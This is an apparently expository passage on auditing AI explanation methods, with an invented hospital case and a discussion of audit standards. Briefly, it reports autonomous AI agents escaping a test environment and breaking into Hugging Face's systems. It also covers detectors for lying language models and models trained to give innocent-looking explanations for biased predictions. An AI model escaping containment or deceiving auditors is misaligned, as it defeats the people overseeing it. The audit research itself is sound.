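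One remedy is to treat similar explanations as the same. SHAP's true consistency is 1, but on the census data its estimate was 0.02 with exact scores and 0.95 after coarse rounding. On a chess dataset, the estimate stayed at 0 after the same rounding, so the auditor has to look for a grouping that works. Measured consistency also depends on who is in the sample. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two populations with different shares of high earners, anchors had the highest consistency in one and SHAP in the other, so a good result for last year's applicants may not hold for this year's.

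### What more access makes checkable

An auditor who can query the model freely can invent cases in the region an explanation covers, instead of waiting for them to occur. The number of queries needed to check the explanation then doesn't depend on how small that region is. This works only if the invented cases resemble real ones and the provider answers with the model it uses for customers.

If the provider also explains each answer honestly, a few queries can reveal a lot about the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model ever responds to a given feature, such as a postcode that stands in for race. For a linear model, one closest counterfactual is enough. The shortest path across a flat decision boundary is parallel to the model's weights, so a feature that stays the same in the counterfactual has a weight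 of zero. In the worst case, anchors give no more information than the decisions alone. For decision trees, the number of queries can grow with the number of nodes.

An auditor can also ignore the explanations and query random pairs of inputs that differ only in the postcode. If at least 1% of such pairs get different decisions, an auditor who tests about 300 pairs has a 95% chance of finding one. This takes longer than using one counterfactual, but it doesn't rely on the provider's explanations being true.

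Queries can't show whether the answers are genuine. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained detectors on 1,500 small classifiers and varied the information the detectors received. Detectors given only the yes-or-no prediction performed at about the level of guessing (an AUROC of 0.50), however many queries or parameters they had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by a further 0.05.

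These classifiers had only five inputs, and the detector judged each response separately. An auditor who compared many answers from one model for contradictions might do better. But the result fits the idea that it's harder to fake consistent activations across several layers than to fake one word.

In Goyal and colleagues' tests, whether extra access or extra data helped an auditor more depended on the task. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, extra queries reduced the error by up to 0.10, while extra access reduced it by at most 0.03. For detecting lies by language models, access to one hidden layer with 100 transcripts gave slightly better results (AUROC 0.92) than 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers (0.90). Detectors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. The tests didn't cover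 explanations, but the access needed to audit them should also depend on the claim being checked.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Published decisions and explanations | Whether a rule fits other cases in its region, if the region is large | Small regions, and methods that state no region |
| Free queries | Whether a counterfactual is true, whether it survives the applicant's actual plan, and whether a feature can change the decision | Whether customers get the same model, and any claim about activations |
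| Weights and activations | Whether the method really gives this explanation, the exact region for a decision tree, and claims about circuits or verbalizers that predict the effect of an intervention | Whether these are the weights in use, and why the model learned the behaviour |
| Training data and code | Whether the reference data were a reasonable choice, whether the explanation survives retraining, and whether a suspected cause is in the data | Which of several defensible explanations the provider should have given |

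Even an auditor with complete access can't settle the last entry, because Bordt and colleagues' point about the provider's choices holds even when nothing is secret. They also argue that an examiner who can test the decisions directly has little use for the explanations. That is right for questions such as whether a bank discriminates, but applicants will still act on the bank's explanations, so someone has to check those too.

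*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for safety audits of leading AI companies, based largely on how much access auditors have. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks querying a system and accept most of the company's statements without checking them, so they can't detect deliberate concealment. Audits at the second level last months and add partial access to the model's internals, which can reveal whether a company reported only its favourable results. The third level includes full access to the weights and the training data, and the fourth aims to rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible in January 2026.

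Companies largely decide how much outsiders see, apart from what the law lets authorities demand. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

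### Proofs about a secret model

Companies resist giving auditors access mainly to protect trade secrets and private data. Cryptography can partly address these concerns by letting a company prove statements about its model without revealing the model.

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built such a system for LIME. With a bank as the provider, it works as follows:

1. The bank publishes a *commitment* to its model's weights. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the weights but ties the bank to them, so it can't swap in other weights later. The settings for LIME are either public or committed in the same way.
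2. A customer sends her data and a random number. The bank has already committed to a random number of its own. The two numbers together determine which altered copies of her data LIME will use, so neither side can choose them.
3. The bank returns the prediction, the explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the explanation came from the committed weights and the agreed procedure but reveals nothing else about the weights.
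4. The customer's software checks the proof.

LIME fits its simple model by solving an optimisation problem. For this step, the proof only has to show that the solution is close to the best one, which is easier than finding it. For networks with two layers of 16 units and 14 to 23 input features, the bank took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof. The customer took about 0.12 seconds to check it, and the proof was 13 kilobytes.

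The computation needed for a proof rises steeply with model size. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that proving a single output of a leading model takes far too much time and computing power for commercial use, and that none of the four vendors it studied offers such proofs. Proving a LIME explanation would mean proving many outputs, because the proof has to cover the model's prediction for every altered copy, and these experiments used 300 copies.

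Auditors can also have an untrusted provider run most of an evaluation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a simple version. To catch an error of size g in a claimed accuracy rate, the auditor draws about 1/g² fresh cases, or 10,000 if g is one percentage point. The provider reports whether the model got each one right. The auditor checks that the average matches the claim, then re-evaluates about 1/g of the cases, here 100, chosen at random. If the average matches but the claim is off by one percentage point, about 1% of the reported results must be false, so around 100 checks will probably find one.

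Couteau and colleagues apply their protocols to accuracy, fairness and calibration, not to explanations. The local loss of an explanation is the same kind of average, so the protocols could probably be applied to it too. They would reduce the number of evaluations, but the auditor would still have to collect all 10,000 cases. They would therefore not remove the main obstacle that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found, which is the shortage of cases when regions are tiny.

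A valid proof from ExpProof establishes that the bank ran LIME correctly on the model it committed to. It doesn't establish that the model is fair, because a bank could commit to a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased predictions. Yadav and colleagues note that preventing this also requires a proof of how the bank trained the model. The commitment stops the bank from changing LIME's settings for a particular customer, but the bank may have chosen settings that suit it in general. The proof covers the model's prediction, so it can't show whether an employee later overruled it.

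The proof also doesn't make LIME a better method. Yadav and colleagues list faithfulness, stability and robustness to manipulation as separate requirements that their system doesn't address. An explanation can be exactly what LIME computes and still be uninformative in the sense that Günther and colleagues define. A customer who checks the proof can be sure the bank didn't make up the scores, but she learns nothing new about whether acting on them would get her the loan.

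## How an audit of explanations is carried out

An audit of explanations has to test more than whether the provider ran its method as promised. Researchers have published most of the necessary tests separately, and an auditor can combine them into nine steps. The auditor sets the failure criteria for each step before seeing any results.

| Step | What the auditor records | What counts as failure |
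|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the decision it serves | The claim in testable words, who acts on it, and the pass marks | Nobody can name a result that would refute the claim |
| 2. Freeze the versions | Model, data, explanation software, settings and screen text | The frozen version differs from the one in use |
| 3. Reproduce the explanation | Original and recomputed outputs, with every mismatch | Too many mismatches |
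| 4. Run nulls | The same measurement on control systems | The controls do about as well as the real model |
| 5. Vary defensible settings | Every setting tried, and how many analyses agree | Agreement below the pass mark |
| 6. Intervene on the model, or predict unseen cases | Predicted and actual result for each case | Too many wrong predictions, or a simpler rule does as well |
| 7. Try a known-answer model | What the auditor built in, with hits and false alarms | The method misses it, or reports it where it is absent |
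| 8. Test the readers | The conclusions that intended readers draw | Readers draw conclusions that the tests don't support |
| 9. Issue a verdict | Claims that passed and failed, scope, and expiry conditions | The verdict covers more than the tests did |

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model of 200 decision trees to predict the chance that a patient will return within 30 days of going home. If the risk is above 30%, a screen shows the discharge nurse the risk and the three features with the highest SHAP scores. Nurses have time to arrange one follow-up per patient, so they usually choose it based on the first feature. For "number of medicines" they book a pharmacist, and for "lives alone" a home visit. The supplier describes the first feature as "the main reason" for the risk.

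### From a vague claim to a reproduced explanation

"Main reason" could mean several things, so in step 1 the auditor replaces it with two claims:

- *Claim A:* if the first feature had a typical value, the predicted risk would fall by at least 5 percentage points.
- *Claim B:* the same change to the second or third feature would lower the risk by less.

"Typical" means the median for patients of similar age and diagnosis, which avoids many impossible combinations. Claim B matters because the nurses can arrange only one follow-up. The auditor requires Claim A to hold for 90% of high-risk patients and Claim B for 80%, and decides to report results for patients older than 85 separately.

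In step 2, the auditor stores a digital fingerprint of the model file, along with the SHAP settings, the reference data and the text on the screen. The fingerprint matches that of the model running on the wards, so this step passes.

Auditors also need to freeze the claims before checking them against new results. *XAI-Refine* (2026) studied models that estimate a person's age from brain scans. The researchers collected 32 claims that a particular connection in the scan data pushes the estimate up or down, and 29 passed an intervention test. They did not change any claim after seeing results from further random seeds or from the test scans. A claim counted as confirmed only if its connection stayed in the top 5% for importance and still pushed the estimate in the same direction.

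In step 3, the auditor recomputes the explanations for 400 past high-risk patients. The first feature matches what the nurses saw for 398 of them. In the other two cases, somebody had corrected a laboratory result after the patient went home. The auditor had allowed up to four mismatches. More than four would have ended the audit, because the later steps would have tested explanations the nurses never saw.

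### Controls and rival settings

For the null test in step 4, the auditor trains 99 copies of the model on shuffled outcomes, so that none can learn which patients return. The auditor then runs the whole procedure on each copy's highest-risk patients. Giving the first feature a typical value lowers the predicted risk by 9 points on average in the real model, and by at most 2 points in the copies. The real model's drop is the largest of the 100, so p = 0.01 and the step passes. This shows only that the scores reflect something the model learned from the outcomes.

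The explanations do worse in step 5. The auditor combines three reference datasets, two ways of filling in absent features and two output scales, which gives 12 analyses per patient. The supplier accepts all 12 as ways to find "the main reason". The auditor requires at least 10 of the 12 to rank the same feature first for at least 80% of patients. That level of agreement is reached for only 248 of the 400 patients (62%).

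Most of the disagreement is between the number of medicines and the number of long-term conditions, which tend to rise together. If the screen merged them into one entry, 344 patients (86%) would meet the criterion. But the auditor found this fix by looking at the failures, so the hospital has to test it on new patients before relying on it.

### Interventions and planted reasons

In step 6, the auditor takes 400 new high-risk patients, changes one feature at a time and reruns the model.

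| Patients | Claim A holds | Claim B holds |
|---|---|---|
| Aged up to 85 (350) | 332 (95%) | 234 (67%) |
| Over 85 (50) | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) |
| All (400) | 372 (93%) | 264 (66%) |

Claim A passes overall but fails for patients over 85, and Claim B fails in both groups. The auditor also tries ranking "previous admissions" first for every patient, which needs no explanation method. Claim A would then hold for 284 patients (71%), so the SHAP scores add information.

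*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) provides a ready-made version of this test. It checks whether changing the top feature moves the prediction by at least 0.05, and whether the order of the scores matches the order of the measured effects. The match is scored as (r + 1)/2, where r is the rank correlation, with a default threshold of 0.5.

Suppose one patient's three features have scores of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.04, and changing them lowers the risk by 6, 9 and 2 points, respectively. The rank correlation is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.75. The explanation meets both thresholds, but Claim B is false for this patient because the second feature has the largest effect. An auditor who used the default thresholds without first specifying the claim would miss this problem.

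For step 7, the auditor alters the recorded outcomes so that patients discharged on a Friday return more often, then retrains copies of the model on them. The auditor confirms that the copies have learned this pattern by changing only the day of discharge. The explanations list "day of discharge" among their three features for 88% of the Friday patients, compared with 4% for copies trained on the unaltered outcomes. Passing required at least 80% for the first figure and at most 10% for the second.

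A second set of copies learns to assign a higher risk only to patients who both live alone and take more than ten medicines. The screen lists both features for 41% of these patients, below the same 80% pass mark. SHAP splits the credit for the combination between the two features, so each can rank below other features. Nurses therefore can't use the list to rule out that such a combination affects the predicted risk.

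### What the nurses conclude

In step 8, 40 nurses look at a screen with "number of medicines" at the top and answer two questions. The pass mark is 32 correct answers to each. The first question is whether the model's estimate would fall if the number were typical, and 33 nurses answer correctly. The second is whether taking the patient off some medicines would make a return to hospital less likely. Only 11 choose the correct answer, which is that they can't tell from the screen. A long list of medicines may only be a sign of serious illness, and stopping one could harm the patient.

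The hospital adds a note about this to the screen and tests 40 other nurses. This time 24 answer correctly, which is still too few to pass. This could be expected from the online experiment by Xuan and colleagues, in which a brief note left most misreadings in place.

### The verdict

The auditor then writes out the result:

> The audit supports the claim that, for high-risk patients aged up to 85, the first feature on the screen matters to the model's estimate. Giving that feature a typical value lowered the estimated risk by at least 5 points in 95% of cases. The audit does not support the claims that the first feature matters more than the second or third, that the list is reliable for patients over 85, that a combination of features the screen doesn't list is unimportant, or that changing a listed feature would help the patient. The supplier must stop using the words "main reason". Until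 a revised screen passes the reader test, nurses may use the list only to decide which parts of the patient's record to check, not to choose a follow-up or change a patient's medicines. This verdict expires after 12 months, or earlier if anyone changes the model, the explanation settings, the reference data or the screen, or if Claim A fails for more than 12 of 100 patients in a monthly check.

The verdict doesn't require the hospital to withdraw the model, whose predictions may be good. It restricts what staff may do with the explanations.

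### Why the results should stay separate

Some auditors combine their results into one number. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) audits SHAP and LIME on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. It measures robustness, which is high if adding small random noise to the input barely changes the explanation, and fidelity, which should be high if the explanation's top features matter to the model. It then averages the two to get a Trust Score.

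An empty explanation can score high on robustness. The XGBoost model predicted almost perfectly, and for some of its cases SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. An explanation that is all zeros before and after noise is added counts as perfectly robust. XGBoost with SHAP had the highest robustness in the audit, at 0.978.

The fidelity measure has a more serious fault. Its formula is

F = 1 − |prediction − prediction with the top features masked| / |prediction|.

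Ralinirina and colleagues read a value of F near 1 as a sign that the top features matter, but the formula gives a value near 1 when masking those features hardly changes the prediction. For their neural network, masking LIME's top three features changed the prediction by about 1.6% on average (F = 0.984), while masking SHAP's changed it by about 16% (F = 0.839). SHAP's features mattered more, yet LIME got the better Trust Score, 0.812 against 0.729, so anyone who chose a method by its Trust Score could have chosen the worse one. Their broader conclusion, that an accurate model can have useless explanations, still holds because it rests on the zeros.

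*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) avoids this by reporting separate results for properties such as agreement with the model, repeatability and stability under attack, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. It concludes only that the evidence supports technical screening before investigators use the explanations, and notes that their actual work needs a separate study. The invented hospital also needs separate results for each step, because an average would hide the nurses' misreading, which could do the most harm.

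### Auditing claims about mechanisms

Claims about circuits and internal features need more specialised checks. Lan and colleagues propose guidelines for each method, including these:

| Method | Known danger | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Mistaking a correlation for a cause | A follow-up intervention |
| Activation patching | The result depends on the corrupted prompts | Several kinds of prompt, and how much the results vary |
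| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | A feature stays inactive in some cases of its supposed concept | The share of cases it catches, and an intervention to examine the misses |
| Steering | The effect weakens on unfamiliar inputs | Tests on varied benchmarks |

A hypothetical medical study illustrates how an audit works. A model reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. The study's researchers use activation patching and then claim that certain components do the reasoning. The auditors define the behaviour, collect the code and random seeds, and check that the corrupted prompts replace the symptoms with realistic alternatives. They then reproduce the main results on new data.

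The study passes all of these checks but fails on its measure of success, the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the raw scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several components that had looked important have no effect or a negative one. For example, suppose the model gives 25% to each of the two labels and 50% to other words. If patching a component eliminates the other words, both labels rise to 50%, so the probability of "urgent" doubles even though the component does nothing to distinguish the labels. Although the finding is fully reproducible, it doesn't support the study's claim, and the auditors reject the study for clinical use until the researchers repeat it with a better measure.

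Lan and colleagues also built a small tool for checking claims that a minimal circuit performs a task. A language model reads the written explanation and marks it on ten items, including evidence that the circuit is sufficient and necessary, tests on new data, interventions and null baselines. A sample explanation of a circuit for the name-completion task passed eight. The two it failed were repeating the search with several random seeds and exploring ties, where the search could equally well have removed either of two components.

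A score of eight out of ten is too high, because both failures concern whether a different circuit would have done as well, and Chen and colleagues found very different circuits for the same task. One of the eight passes was only for claiming that the circuit is minimal. The tool also checks whether the text reports the evidence but doesn't rerun any experiments, so an invented result could pass.

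Lan and colleagues sketch a scale of evidence grades, from A to E, that covers only how minimal a circuit is, meaning how close it is to having no unnecessary parts. A program would estimate this from the performance lost when each connection is removed and give a score between 0 and 1, with grade cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60. Even an A would not rule out other circuits of the same size. Lan and colleagues report no trial of the grades. GRADE, the medical system they cite as a precedent, is broader and rates the quality and certainty of medical studies.

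Lan and colleagues mainly propose continuous public review. Researchers would post replications, negative results and objections on a shared platform at any time, and the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Each claim would link to the assumptions it depends on. If somebody refuted an assumption, everyone following the claim would get a warning. These warnings would usefully supplement the expiry conditions in a verdict, which cover only changes the auditor anticipated. The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on users they have not recruited.

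### Standards and official guidance

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies that publish jointly, issued a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes methods and the objectives they suit. About two of its roughly 65 pages cover evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, and short sections cover AI auditors and re-evaluation. An ISO/IEC draft from March 2025 defines "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions, which is close to what step 6 measures. An annex lists over-interpretation and excessive persuasion as concerns. The specification gives auditors a shared vocabulary, but they still have to derive pass marks from the claim and the decision.

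The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* describes a workshop on explaining medical AI held by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA. Participants agreed that different groups need different explanations. Developers need to fix faults, regulators need proof of safety, and clinicians need to know whether a suggestion fits medical practice. An auditor should therefore run the reader test separately for each group. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page states that these workshop reports are not formal guidance.

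The United States has come closer to officially requiring such audits. In a 2025 report cited by Lan and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said its examiners had required lenders to rigorously validate the methods they use to produce their stated reasons for refusing credit.

### Must two auditors reach the same conclusion?

Mahale makes agreement part of the definition of an audit: "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." If auditors can reach different conclusions, a provider can hire several and publish the most favourable report. Mahale's acceptance rule would limit this by requiring most of the defensible analyses to agree.

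The opposing view is that auditors may reasonably want to know different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right description depends on what the description is for. But it also holds that finding the best explanation becomes an objective problem once a researcher has fixed the questions, the permitted form of explanation and the measure of error.

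Auditors who apply the same rubric can still disagree. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, had two people judge 30 interpretability papers by the same rubric. On whether a paper disclosed the assumptions behind its causal claims, the two agreed 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Either 19 or 26 of the papers offered a performance measure in place of those assumptions, depending on how disagreements were settled.

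Lin and Liu consider one result secure, which is that none of the 30 papers had a section on such assumptions. However, the two judges saw only abstracts and basic details, which would not have shown such a section. A smaller audit gives better evidence because it searched the main text of ten papers and also found none, but it had a single judge and a hand-picked sample.

Language models did not agree much better. Joshi and colleagues had seven of them rate how strongly 186 claims were worded, and all seven gave the same rating for only 34%. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated its main analysis with a fixed prompt, the share of claims that could be read too strongly fell from 53.5% to 41.9%.

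These were judgements about wording, which are more open to interpretation than measurements. Two auditors of the invented hospital might choose different claims in step 1, and a cautious one might restrict the screen further in step 9. But if they test the same claims on the same frozen model and patients, both should find that Claim A holds for 372 of 400. It seems reasonable to require auditors to agree on steps 2 to 7 and to give written reasons for their choices in steps 1 and 9.

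### Whether checklists create false assurance

Supporters of checklists can point to MIAME, a biology standard that lists the minimum researchers must report about certain gene experiments so that others can interpret and repeat them. A checklist also helps an outsider see what is missing. Joshi and colleagues offer seven questions, including what the method measured, how strong the claim is and which alternatives remain. If the claim is stronger than the method allows, the researcher has to improve the method or weaken the claim. Lin and Liu want all researchers who make a causal claim in a paper to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

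The objection to these lists is that a completed form looks much the same whether the work behind it was careful or careless. The papers that propose the lists acknowledge this concern. Lin and Liu accept that boilerplate sections could be written just for show, and Joshi and colleagues don't want their questions used as a scorecard. Lan and colleagues warn of "a false sense of rigor" and say that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

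Others object that the field is too young, or changes too fast, for any standard, and that a fixed list of tests could reward researchers for running outdated ones. Lan and colleagues reply that general approaches such as patching and steering are likely to last, and that early drafts of a standard would at least make disagreements explicit.

A checklist is more useful when each entry gives the result of a test, such as "Real model 9 points, best of 99 controls 2 points", which another auditor can reproduce or refute. An entry like "Null test completed: yes" reassures readers without giving the result. A checklist that records results and lists the failures first would be much harder to fill in carelessly.

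### Who should audit, and who should pay

A provider's own staff have full access to the system and can repeat the tests after every update. But as Bordt and colleagues pointed out, a provider may benefit from explanations that nobody can contest. An outside firm has less reason to protect the product, though a firm that the provider chooses and pays still has a reason to please its client. A regulator could assign auditors and charge providers a fee. This would weaken that incentive but require expertise that many regulators lack.

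Lan and colleagues prefer standards from an open community to standards from an authority, which could be corrupted or give opaque reasons. They admit that checking other people's work currently brings little prestige, and they hope that public records of reviews will help reviewers' careers. Volunteers can examine open models and published papers, but a hospital can't give them its patients' records.

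Some audit steps cost much more than others. Joshi and colleagues estimate that all the language model ratings in their study cost about $139. Tests with people cost more. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which concerns whether different groups receive equally good explanations, divides its audit accordingly. It sets four automated steps as the minimum for any system and adds two more, which need long-term data and human participants, for high-stakes decisions under regulatory scrutiny.

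It would be sensible for the provider to pay for the automated steps at every release, and for an auditor whom the provider did not choose to repeat a sample of them and run the reader test. In the invented hospital, 80 nurses in two groups of 40 would each spend half an hour on the test. That is 40 hours of staff time, which is reasonable for a system that affects thousands of patients.

### Auditing explanations or only behaviour

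Some people would spend the money on testing the model's behaviour instead, because wrong predictions can harm patients directly and the hospital can check predictions against who returned. Tests of explanations are harder to interpret and often disputed, which strengthens Bordt and colleagues' case for testing decisions directly. Lan and colleagues discuss a similar view, that steering needs no further proof if it works.

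They reply that somebody still has to define "works" and choose tests that resemble real use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no control and no estimate of uncertainty. In the hospital's case, the predictions could be accurate while the list led nurses to book the wrong follow-up, and a test of the predictions alone would not reveal this.

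A better behavioural audit would test the model, the screen and the nurses together. The hospital could show the list for a random half of high-risk patients, hide it for the rest, and compare how many in each group return. This would measure what matters most to patients, but the hospital would need about 4,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the return rate from 40% to 37%. If the trial found no benefit, it also wouldn't show whether the scores, the screen or the nurses' reading was at fault.

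A supplier that claims its explanations improve care should have to run such a trial. The nine steps give results much sooner, but they show only what staff may conclude from the explanations they already see. If nobody acts on the explanations, the hospital can remove them from the screen and audit only the predictions.
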